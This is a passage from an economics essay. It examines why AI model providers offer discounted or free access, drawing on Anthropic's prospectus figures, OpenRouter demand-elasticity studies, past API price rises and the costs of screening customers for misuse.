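A provider may also charge little at first because a developer who has built on one model finds it costly to move to another. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) models this over two periods. In the first, a single provider chooses a high or a low fee and how open to make its model, from publishing documentation to releasing the model's parameters for download. The developer adapts the model to her application and learns how it behaves in use. In the second, a rival arrives with a low fee. The developer's experience makes it cheaper to stay with the first provider, but the tools and information that provider has published make it cheaper to adapt the rival's model.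 She stays if her experience saves her at least as much as the published material would.

In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, the provider can charge a high fee of 2.5 or a low fee of 0.5. When learning is strong (0.25 on the paper's scale), the formulas imply that the provider earns 7.8 if it charges the high fee, opens its model fully and lets the developer leave. It earns 8.6 if it charges the high fee but publishes less, so that she stays. It earns the most, 9.0, if it charges the low fee. Its earnings are then only 2.6 in the first period but 6.4 in the second, because the low fee encourages the developer to invest in the application and learn more about the model. With slightly weaker learning, the high fee would be more profitable.

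In this example, lock-in doesn't lead to the price rise people often expect, because the rival's low fee forces the provider to charge the low fee in the second period too. The provider gains from keeping a developer who uses its AI model heavily. The example leaves out the provider's cost of answering requests, so it can explain why a provider would charge a low fee, but not why it would accept a loss.

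The provider has less reason to offer the discount if developers can take their experience to a competitor. Xu and colleagues find that the provider then has more trouble keeping the developer. This would apply to a standardised product that works equally well with any model. Xu and colleagues also find that a government subsidy for using models can leave the developer worse off, because the provider may raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

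### Payment in data, other business or a share of revenue

Prompts can compensate a provider for giving developers access if it uses them to improve its models. *Contested Ground* (2025) describes how earlier internet platforms had a feedback loop in which more users generated better data, which led to better services. Hagiu and Wright think ChatGPT probably cannot count on this effect to become dominant. The data might still be worth the cost of a small free allowance. If providers offer the allowance for that reason, customers who let them train on their prompts should get a better deal than those who refuse.

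Customers may also bring profit to another part of the company. Suppose a provider loses $4 a month on a developer's use of its API but earns $6 a month from the storage she rents from its cloud business. The provider can keep up this discount as long as she rents the storage and would not rent it without the discount. Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, argues that such spillovers can make below-cost prices permanent, without the firm ever recovering its losses in the same market. A rival without other businesses has to match the subsidy or risk losing too many customers to survive.

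Chen's evidence comes from food delivery in China, not from AI. Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me had about 95% of that market, yet JD.com's entry in early 2025 set off a subsidy war that cost an estimated 100 billion yuan in six months. This evidence fits the theory only loosely, because Chen reports typical delivery margins of 10–15% for the market leaders, whereas in the model both firms lose money on deliveries. The model also appears to contain a sign error, since a firm's market share falls when it raises its own subsidy. The basic argument about spillovers is sound without the model, but the claim that permanent losses are the only stable outcome needs better support.

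*Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) proposes that providers give developers free use of the API and take 20–30% of what their applications earn. Every application would have to use the provider's payment system. At a rate of 25%, a legal-advice application with 1,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would owe the provider $5,000 a month, and an application without revenue would owe nothing.

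Tchuente Mondjo works out the best rate in a simple case. A developer who puts in effort e earns revenue e, at a personal cost of e²/2, and her application generates e requests, each of which costs the provider c. If the provider takes a share α, she does best to choose e = 1 − α, and the provider earns

profit = (1 − α)(α − c).

The best share is (1 + c)/2, or 60% when c is 0.2. That is at least twice the proposed rate, and at 25% the provider would earn less than a quarter of the maximum. In this example, a price of 0.6 per request would have the same effect as the 60% share, because requests are proportional to revenue. A revenue share has a different effect from a per-request price when developers cannot afford to pay before they earn, or when some applications earn much more per request than others.

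Rochet and Tirole report a further advantage of the royalties that console makers collect on games. A developer may worry that once she has spent money on a game, the console maker will overcharge players and leave her with few customers. A royalty reassures her because the console maker earns more when more games are sold. A revenue share would likewise give an AI provider an interest in how much end users spend, which would bring the API closer to a two-sided platform than a charge per token does.

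### Telling the explanations apart

Prices alone will rarely show which explanation is right, and a free tier can serve several purposes at once. Xu and colleagues warn that a low fee followed by loyal customers could also result from a better model, complementary products or good marketing. They suggest giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then measuring how much work each team needs to adapt it to a new task. Evidence about who gets the discount and how long it lasts would help test the other explanations.

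| Explanation | Who gets the discount? | For how long? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided subsidy | Developers whose applications attract end users to the provider | As long as another developer adds enough value for end users | Developers get the same discount when their end users never deal with the provider |
| Menu of budgets | Usually heavy users, per token | Permanently | The provider keeps selling a plan that loses money overall |
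| Freemium | Newcomers and light users | Until they outgrow the free allowance | Too few free users ever pay, and the provider keeps the free tier anyway |
| Low price to win loyalty | Developers who would find it hard to move later | At first, and longer if rivals stay cheap | Experience with a model does not make it cheaper to keep using |
| Payment in data | Customers who let the provider train on their prompts | As long as new prompts improve the models | Customers who refuse get the same discount |
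| Gains in other businesses | Customers likely to buy the provider's other products | Indefinitely | Discounted customers bring no extra business elsewhere |
| Revenue share | Developers whose applications earn little or nothing so far | Until the application earns money | The provider gives free access without any claim on revenue |

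## Who gets frontier models below cost today?

People who use a model for free get it below cost. It is harder to tell whether any paying customers do, because AI companies rarely publish what a request costs them. The best place to start is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which gave outsiders their first look at the company's audited annual accounts.

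### What Anthropic's customers pay

Developers pay Anthropic by the token. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists these prices for late 2026. The last column applies them to the invented firm that answers tenants' letters, assuming each letter uses 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, with no hidden reasoning.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 10,000 letters |
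|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $80 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $160 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $400 |

Developers pay less for text they send repeatedly and for work that can wait. Large customers can also get lower token rates by promising to spend a minimum amount over several years (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Individual subscribers pay $20 a month for the Pro plan and $100 or $200 for Max, which has higher limits. The Team plan costs $25 or $125 per person per month, or 20% less with annual billing. The self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 per person per month, but the company also pays API rates for whatever its employees use. The same work can therefore cost a programmer's employer much more on Enterprise than it would cost the programmer on Max.

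Most office workers use too little for this to matter much. Enterprise users who don't write code average under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

### What the 85% margin measures

Kahn reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion for the tokens served to customers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was therefore 85%. It spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar they paid. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* also drew attention to a margin of 85% after the prospectus came out.

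Most of Anthropic's spending on computing is not included in those 15 cents. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the same six months, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Even if the whole cost of revenue was for computing, almost three-quarters of the computing spending went to something else, presumably mostly training and research. Kahn gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing alone. That is more than the $8.95 billion total, so perhaps it includes researchers' pay.

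Anthropic also compares its revenue with its entire computing bill. Revenue was 2.08 times that bill in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and 1.72 times in the third, according to Sacra. Investors can use these ratios to judge whether the company can pay for its next model. The ratios are less useful for finding a subsidy, because the bill includes training, which costs the same whether or not a particular customer sends another request.

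The 15 cents also leave out part of the cost of selling a token. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each of them. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the accounts were public, explains that Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the cloud company's share under sales and marketing. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost Anthropic $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone to the cloud companies, Anthropic would still have kept 66% of its revenue after paying them and serving its customers.

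Accountants also have to decide how to split the cost of chips that a company uses for both research and serving customers. Moving $1 billion from research to serving would lower the margin from 85% to 79%. That change is noticeable to a shareholder, but the average price would still be far above the average cost.

### Do paying customers cover their costs?

An average margin of 85% could hide a large loss on one group of customers. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. In the first half of 2026, customers who pay by use brought in about $13.1 billion, which leaves about $3.2 billion from subscriptions. If Anthropic had spent the whole $2.4 billion on serving the customers who pay by use, revenue from them would still have been more than five times the cost. If it had spent it all on serving subscribers, revenue from them would have been a third more than the cost.

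So neither group as a whole got Claude below cost, provided that the $2.4 billion includes everything Anthropic spent on answering their requests. The groups only roughly match developers and end users, since programmers subscribe too and some customers who pay by use are companies whose employees work in Anthropic's own applications. Anthropic could also lose money on one plan, such as Max, and cover the loss with profit from Pro.

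Serving one more request may cost more or less than the average request. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was evidently short of chips. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

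If an extra request ran on capacity that cost twice the average, serving it would take 30 cents of each dollar the customer paid. Capacity would have to cost nearly seven times the average to take the whole dollar. Anthropic does not say how much more it paid, but a premium that large seems unlikely. An ordinary developer paying the list price was therefore probably profitable to serve, even in a quarter when the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

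Price cuts have not changed this much so far. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is a little over 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. A customer's bill can also fall without reducing the provider's margin. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If a new model needs 40% fewer tokens for a task, and each token costs the same to produce, the customer's bill and the provider's cost fall together.

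### A heavy coding subscriber

Subscriptions look most like a subsidy when a programmer runs a coding agent for much of the day. The agent repeatedly sends the model the same files and conversation, so most of its input is cached text, which is cheap.

Suppose a subscriber on the $200 Max plan uses Opus 5.5, and her limits allow the following use in a month. The quantities are invented, and so is the assumption that rereading stored text costs a tenth of the usual input price.

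| Use in a month | Price per million tokens | Value at list price |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens of new input | $4 | $200 |
| 1,000 million tokens of stored text, reread | $0.40 | $400 |
| 20 million tokens of output | $20 | $400 |
| Total | | $1,000 |

She pays $200 a month for tokens that would cost $1,000 at list price. Anthropic gives up $800 a month in revenue only if she would otherwise have bought the same tokens through the API, and she might well have used far fewer. If serving her costs 15% of the list price, or $150, Anthropic makes a profit of $50 a month on her.

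The result depends on the cost of capacity and on how much she uses.

| Monthly use at list price | Profit or loss if serving costs 15% of list price | Profit or loss if it costs 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $125 profit | $50 profit |
| $1,000 | $50 profit | $100 loss |
| $3,000 | $250 loss | $700 loss |

The 15% is probably too high as an average. It comes from dividing Anthropic's costs by what customers paid, and many of them paid less than the list price. Suppose subscribers provide $20 of every $100 in revenue but use tokens that would cost $60 at list price. All the tokens would be worth $140 at list price, and the $15 that Anthropic spends on serving them would be about 11% of that. At that rate, the same programmer would cost Anthropic about $110 a month. The 30% column is more accurate if her extra work forces Anthropic to rent chips at short notice.

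The plan is a subsidy only if heavy users are common enough to push its total cost above its total fees. If nine subscribers each use $500 worth of tokens and a tenth uses $3,000 worth, the ten of them pay $2,000 and cost $1,125 at the lower rate, so the other nine more than cover the loss on the tenth. Anthropic publishes neither the total cost of Max nor its total fees.

A subscriber who stays within the plan's limits has no reason to save tokens, and someone who shares or resells an account can use the whole allowance.

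The Enterprise plan's pricing suggests a commercial reason for the discount. An employer would pay $1,020 for the same month's work, including the $20 seat. Large companies get administrative and security features and can probably afford more than individuals, who might switch to another provider's coding tool if they faced the same bill. Charging the two differently is profitable for Anthropic even if no end user benefits from what either builds.

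### What free use and credits cost

Anthropic's accounts are less clear about free users. The cost of tokens served to "customers" may or may not include them, because a company could count their use as part of its service or as marketing. Suppose free users cost Anthropic $800 million in the first half of 2026. If the $2.4 billion includes that sum, the margin on paying customers was 90%. If Anthropic counted it elsewhere, the margin was 85% on paying customers and 80% after including free users. Paying customers cover their costs either way, but the actual amount spent on free users could be very different from $800 million.

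More detail about use would help settle this. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, the filing omits token volumes, revenue and cost per token, and how much of the contracted computing capacity is in use. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require such figures, as it already requires oil companies to report their production and cost per barrel. For a study of subsidies, the figures would also have to separate free use from paid use.

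Serving free users may be expensive for the largest providers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users the same month, according to Sacra. A billion free users would cost $6 billion a year to serve at 50 cents each per month, or $600 million at 5 cents. The actual cost depends on which model they use and how much they use it.

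OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, a cheap paid plan. Advertisers could then cover part of the cost of serving free users, as they do for newspaper readers. This is the clearest case among AI providers of the two-sided pricing that Rochet, Tirole and Armstrong described, with end users as the favoured group. Anthropic has ruled out advertisements and ran a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep them out of Claude. It has to recover the cost of its free users in another way, most obviously by turning some of them into subscribers. If a free user costs 50 cents a month and a Pro subscriber pays $20 but costs $5, each subscriber covers the cost of 30 free users.

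Credits cost a provider much less than their face value if the recipient would not otherwise have bought the tokens. At Anthropic's average cost, a start-up that spends $1,000 of credits uses about $150 of computing. Anthropic earns $850 if the start-up later buys $1,000 of tokens, so the programme breaks even if a little over one recipient in six does so. But if the start-up would have bought the tokens anyway, Anthropic loses $1,000 in revenue. Providers therefore have good reason to restrict credits to students, researchers and young companies, who are less likely to be able to pay.

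### OpenAI's losses are not evidence of cheap tokens

OpenAI lost far more money than Anthropic in 2025, which people sometimes take as proof that it sells its models below cost. It had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The newsletter relies on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of its total costs, went to Microsoft.

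The $34 billion includes the cost of developing future models, so a company could lose this much and still make a good profit on every token it sells. Anthropic also made a $693 million operating loss in the first half of 2026, even though it kept 85% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. Figures for 2025 may also be a poor guide to prices in late 2026. By Tully's account, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025 and more than two dollars six months later.

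OpenAI has cut its API prices aggressively to win developers, according to Sacra. Whether the new prices are below cost depends on how large its margin was before the cuts. A provider that spends 15 cents to serve each dollar's worth of tokens can halve its price and still have a gross margin of 70%. OpenAI's costs may be higher or lower.

Comparisons of the two companies' margins also depend on how each records sales through partners. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud marketplace that keeps $20, and the tokens cost $15 to serve. The provider reports a gross margin of 85% if it records $100 of revenue and treats the $20 as a marketing expense, but 81% if it records only the $80 it receives.

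### Developers, end users or newcomers?

Whether a customer gets a subsidy depends more on being new, small or unwilling to pay than on being a developer or an end user.

| Group | What they pay | Compared with the cost of serving them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's customers who pay by use, as a group | List price, or a negotiated discount | Far above it |
| Anthropic's subscribers, as a group | A flat fee | Above it in the first half of 2026 |
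| The heaviest coding subscribers | A flat fee far below list price | Possibly below it |
| Developers on Google's free API tier | Nothing, up to a limit | Below it |
| Start-ups, students and researchers with credits | Nothing until the credits run out | Below it |
| Users of free chat applications | Nothing, though some may see advertisements | Below it, unless advertisements make up the difference |

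Anthropic's negotiated discounts go to customers who commit to spending more, and Google's free tier is open even to developers building private tools that no end user will see. Both look more like ordinary discounts within one group of customers than a subsidy paid for by another group. Under a two-sided subsidy, Anthropic would offer its lowest prices to developers whose applications attract end users to Claude, and would keep those prices low after the developers had grown.

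The theory may still explain part of the price. In Armstrong's model, a platform can give developers a discount for the benefit they bring to end users and still charge them more than they cost. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it would charge if applications brought it no other benefit. Platforms can also attract developers without cutting prices. In 2026, Anthropic committed an initial $100 million to training, technical support and joint marketing for its partners. That is about 0.3% of the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of the year, too little to suggest that Anthropic depends on attracting partners at a loss.

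Freemium pricing explains more of the pattern, since free use is capped and people who want more have to pay. Providers may also want free users' prompts as training data, or hope that people who use a chat application at home will ask for it at work.

Google has more ways than Anthropic to profit from a developer who pays nothing for a model. It sells cloud computing and can build Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones. This gives it a stronger motive to offer free access, and its API has a standing free tier, although Google cut the quotas in December 2025. OpenAI makes new API customers pay in advance. Chen's argument about gains in other businesses predicts a difference in this direction.

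Google's generous free tier has other possible causes, though. Google trains and runs its models on chips it designs itself, which may make free requests cheaper to serve. It may also want to catch up with a rival. And Google can earn money even from developers who choose Claude, because it sells Claude through its cloud service, owns part of Anthropic and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. A free tier that brings developers to Google Cloud may therefore be worth its cost even if they later pay for another company's model.

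The Chinese company Moonshot releases its Kimi models as open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run. A download costs Moonshot almost nothing, and whoever runs the model bears the cost of answering requests. Developers can also pay a hosting company such as Fireworks, which offers Kimi K3 from servers in the United States. Fireworks has no training costs to recover on a model it did not make. Unlike Google, it also has no search engine or phones to promote, so it has little reason to serve established customers at a loss. Its prices could therefore give outsiders a rough upper limit on the cost of serving a model of that size.

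## Does cheaper access bring more developers and more applications?

A two-sided subsidy pays off only if cheap access brings in more developers and they build applications that attract end users. Most data on AI prices measure token use instead, which can rise sharply without any new developers. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. The average request grew from about 1,500 input tokens to more than 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 tokens to 400. A developer whose customers sent the same number of requests as before would have used almost four times as many tokens.

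### How much more do developers buy when the price falls?

A price cut raises revenue only if the price elasticity is above one. *State of AI* compares price and use across models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This is a poor guide to what a price cut would do, because expensive models tend to be better, which hides the effect of price.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, avoid this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. From about 32,500 daily observations, they estimate an elasticity of 1.08, or 1.11 after allowing for lasting differences between hosts. They get 0.55 from the same data when they ignore the differences between models.

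But a host that cuts its price takes some of its new customers from other hosts of the same model. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. If every host cut its price, use would grow less, so Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be well below their estimate. They add that use may respond more over several years, because firms take time to decide whether to adopt AI.

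*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimates demand for 20 groups of models, such as one provider's flagship models, over 27 weeks. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so Lisk uses the average price developers paid in each group. That average also falls when developers switch to a cheaper model within the group.

Lisk's main elasticity estimate of 0.78 depends on a guess that potential demand outside OpenRouter equals use on OpenRouter. Assuming half as much outside demand gives 1.10, and one and a half times as much gives 1.21. At twice as much, the model breaks down and use appears to rise with price. Actual outside demand could be even higher, since Microsoft's Azure handled about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025 alone, roughly what OpenRouter handled in the whole year.

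| Study | What it compares | Elasticity | Revenue after a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | 0.05–0.07 | Falls about 9.5% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same model | 1.08–1.11 | Rises about 1% |
| Lisk, main estimate | Groups of models | 0.78 | Falls 2.3% |
| Lisk, other market sizes | Groups of models | 1.10–1.21 | Rises 1.1–2.2% |

A price cut can raise revenue and still reduce profit. Suppose a provider spends 15 cents to serve each dollar's worth of tokens, as Anthropic does on average. At an elasticity of 1.11, a 10% price cut raises revenue from $100 to about $101.20. The cost of serving customers rises from $15 to about $16.90, so profit falls by about 70 cents.

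Lisk suggests that an elasticity below one may mean that AI companies deliberately charge less than the most profitable short-run price to win users, collect data or create lock-in. A seller with an elasticity of 0.78 would profit by charging more. But an ordinary monopolist's best margin is one divided by the elasticity, which is 83% at an elasticity of 1.21. Anthropic's actual margin is 85%, so at that elasticity its price would already be close to the most profitable short-run level.

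OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly application developers, and disproportionately young firms. They see competing models' prices side by side and can switch models with little technical work. Large companies that negotiate their own contracts mostly buy elsewhere. Developers on OpenRouter are therefore probably quicker than most to switch to a cheaper model. The data also can't show how many people never started building because access was too expensive.

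### A 90% discount

OpenAI came closer to running an experiment in the summer of 2026. On 9 July it released three versions of GPT-5.6: Luna, the cheapest; Terra; and Sol, the most powerful. From 27 July to 14 August, developers on OpenRouter got Luna and Terra at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices for everyone, by roughly 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). For the rest of the sale, Luna cost about 90% less on OpenRouter than at launch, and Terra about 60% less.

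OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose to 13.8 times its earlier level and daily use of Terra to 5.6 times. Use of Sol, which had no discount at the time, rose to only 1.1 times its earlier level. If customers had paid the more deeply discounted prices throughout, their spending would have risen by 38% on Luna and more than doubled on Terra. These responses are larger than one would expect from the studies above.

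Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, because the models were only 18 days old when the sale began. Sol was just as new and barely grew, but it may appeal to different customers. Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, 5.3 of which came from OpenAI's competitors. Most competitors still processed more tokens than before, so the discount may have added some use as well as shifting use between models.

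More than 100,000 customers used the discounted models. OpenRouter doesn't say how many were new to building with AI, which is what matters for a two-sided subsidy. In the six days after the sale, 32% of these customers still used Luna or Terra at least a little. Total use was higher than during the sale, so the customers who stayed must have been much heavier users than average. They still paid less than the original price because OpenAI's list-price cuts remained in force.

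Those price cuts may not have been a subsidy either. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits one set of software improvements with helping to reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. A saving of that size would leave the margin on Terra unchanged after its cut. Luna's cut would require much larger savings or a lower margin.

### From cheaper tokens to finished applications

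Tokens are often a small part of the cost of building an application. Suppose the founders of the letter-answering firm spend $30,000 worth of their time on the tool and $300 on tokens to test it. Free tokens would lower that cost by about 1%. Token prices matter more for a free application that uses many tokens, or for a student who has no money to try an idea.

Cheap models seem to attract work that nobody paid a model to do before. Demirer and colleagues tracked use on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, they saw no such replacement, and total use grew as use of the new model did. The growth could also have come from a large developer that happened to join OpenRouter in the same weeks,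 and the researchers measured tokens, not the number of applications.

The most direct evidence on applications concerns the cost of programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI coding tools with similar developers who had not. The tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to work that still needs people. In four large app marketplaces, they found moderately more new applications but no increase in total use.

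MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports an estimate by the data firm Appfigures that 60% more apps came out in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The link between this increase and AI coding tools is a hypothesis. Many of these apps may never call a model once they are finished, in which case they bring an AI provider no further API revenue. A 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, describes applications that do run on models as still "in their infancy, except for a few industries".

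If new applications don't increase total use, they either take users from older applications or have few users. In Armstrong's model, a platform would then have little reason to pay to attract more developers, even if a low price brought in many.

### When free APIs became expensive

Older internet companies have done the opposite and raised the price of APIs that developers had built on. Until July 2018, a website could show 25,000 Google maps a day for free. After that, Google required a billing account and charged $7 per thousand standard interactive maps, less a $200 monthly credit. A site that showed 100,000 maps a month went from paying nothing to paying $500 a month. Some developers complained publicly and moved to Mapbox or OpenStreetMap. This shows that the price mattered to them, but not how many applications closed or were never built.

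Twitter ended most free access to its API in 2023. Its new basic plan cost $100 a month, and the press reported that plans for large users started at $42,000 a month. In a survey reported by Reuters, researchers said they had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. That count covers only research projects and relies on the people who chose to answer. Some applications were also lost for reasons other than price. In January 2023, before the new prices, Twitter banned applications that people used in place of its own, which ended popular ones such as Tweetbot.

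Reddit's price rise had a clearer effect. In 2023 it announced a charge of 24 cents per thousand requests. Christian Selig, who made the Reddit reader Apollo, said his application sent seven billion requests a month, which would cost about $20 million a year. Apollo and other well-known readers closed at the end of June. Reddit said more than 90% of applications would stay within its free limits. Both statements can be true because a few applications can account for most of the use, so counting applications would understate the loss to people who relied on Apollo.

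Reddit's daily audience nevertheless grew over the following year. Growth from other sources, such as search engines, could have hidden some loss of users, but the closures evidently did not cause a mass departure. The reader apps competed with Reddit's own app and kept people away from its advertisements, so Reddit may have had little to lose by driving them out. An AI provider could be in the same position with a developer whose product competes with its chat application.

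### Do more developers attract more end users?

Clements and Ohashi studied the American game console market from 1994 to 2002 and found that low console prices helped sell consoles at first, but a wider choice of games did more later. Robin Lee studied the consoles sold between 2000 and 2005 and simulated a market without exclusive games. In the simulation, players bought 7% more consoles and 58% more games, but only the market leader gained. Exclusive games had evidently helped the newcomers win players.

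Players have to buy a particular console to play an exclusive game, but the letting agents don't have to buy anything from the company whose model drafts their letters. The console results are therefore most relevant to applications that work only inside a chat assistant.

None of the studies of OpenRouter or Azure measures whether people value an assistant more when more developers build for it, because their data cover developers' purchases and not end users' choice of assistant. A provider could test this by giving a random group of users access to a new set of outside applications and comparing their subscription and renewal rates with those of other users. Without such evidence, a provider has to justify cheap developer access by what the developers themselves will later spend, or by the other commercial reasons for discounts.

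### How easily can developers leave?

Those later purchases depend on developers staying with the provider. Providers regularly retire old models, and any application that still calls one stops working, so developers have to choose whether to stay. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for the changes that developers made in response. Of about 2,200 changes that named the replacement model, only 8% switched to another provider, and another 16% added a second provider alongside the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest.

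The code is rarely much of an obstacle. Most applications simply send a prompt and use the answer, and Kim finds that for these the typical change modified two files and added six lines. Applications in which the model uses tools needed about 60 added lines. Those built on a fine-tuned model, which the developer had trained further on her own examples, needed almost 700.

Checking that the new model works as well as the old one can take longer. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a developer can't compare two models fairly with a prompt written for one of them, so she should ideally adapt the prompt before testing the replacement. *Prompt Migration* (2025), an account by Tursio's makers, describes how their prompts grew from a few lines to a page because newer models needed longer and more structured ones. Yet fewer than 5% of the changes in Kim's sample mention a set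 of tests. Many developers may just accept the successor their provider recommends.

OpenRouter's users seem much less loyal. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of its tokens at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed ten months earlier, according to Demirer and colleagues. Even in the most loyal groups of new users that *State of AI* describes, only about 40% were still using the same model in the fifth month. Some of the others presumably moved to a newer model from the same provider.

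The two accounts can both be true if established applications keep using the same model while new work goes to whichever model is best or cheapest at the time. Use of OpenRouter tripled in the six months that Lisk studied, and in a market growing that fast, the leading models can change even if no existing application switches.

Many developers also use an alternative to their main model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. On Azure, about half of firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of those firms sent over 90% of their use to a single model. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so its figures are weak evidence about loyalty to a provider.

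When prices change, developers seem to switch mainly between similar models. Lisk estimates that when one closed product becomes 10% more expensive, use of a typical closed competitor rises by 1.3% and use of a typical open-weight one by less than 0.1%. A provider that subsidises developers to keep them from switching to open-weight models may therefore be paying many who would have stayed anyway.

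A provider that offers a temporary discount also spends money on developers who later leave. If the discount costs $10 per developer and 32% stay, as in the first days after OpenRouter's sale, the provider has spent about $31 for each developer it keeps. It could try to recover the money by charging more for its next model. Kim's results suggest that most established applications would accept the successor, but the study did not examine how many would leave if it cost twice as much.

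## Why might cheap access weaken screening, and why might it not?

A low price attracts abusers as well as the developers it is meant for, but a provider could respond by checking customers more carefully. Misuse screening weakens if cheap access gives the provider less information about its customers, makes bans easier to evade, or makes checks less worth their cost. But a provider that already loses money on developers loses even more when some of them are abusers, which gives it a reason to screen them out.

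### What a provider learns from a payment

A payment card can be traced to a person, and it lets the provider refuse a second account that uses the same card. Someone on a free tier may provide only an email address and perhaps a phone number. Stolen and prepaid cards reduce this difference.

A 10-cent charge identifies a customer as well as a $100 charge does, so a low price reduces what the provider knows about its customers mainly when the price is zero and the provider stops asking for a card. A provider could still ask for a card and charge nothing until the customer passes a usage limit, though that would shut out some students and people without cards.

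Checks with a fixed cost are harder to justify for customers who bring in little money. On the free tier described earlier, each developer costs $3 to serve and brings in $4 on average, because 4% of them eventually pay. A $2 identity check on every newcomer would turn that $1 profit into a $1 loss, while checking only those who start to pay would cost 8 cents per newcomer. A provider that thinks only about honest customers will therefore wait until developers pay, leaving free users unchecked. Checking every newcomer pays for itself if it keeps out enough abuse, for instance if one newcomer in five would otherwise use more than $10 of computing.

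Every added screening step also turns away some honest users. People who run online communities have disagreed for decades about whether to require even an account, according to Community Data Science's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*. A firm that expects letting agents to pay it hundreds of dollars a month will provide its founder's passport, but a student with a rough idea may give up. A professional fraudster is likely to be more patient than either. A subsidy is meant to attract people like the student, since the firm would probably have come anyway.

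### When a banned account is cheap to replace

A ban deters abuse only if the abuser loses something by it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can drop a bad reputation by changing their name. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators gain one point each. A player who cheats a cooperator gains two points, and the victim loses one. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

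In Friedman and Resnick's model, players with permanent names cooperate because whoever meets a cheat in the next round will punish him. If new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so established players have to treat newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Established players gain part of what newcomers lose, but about half a point per player is wasted. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, the waste is about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes.

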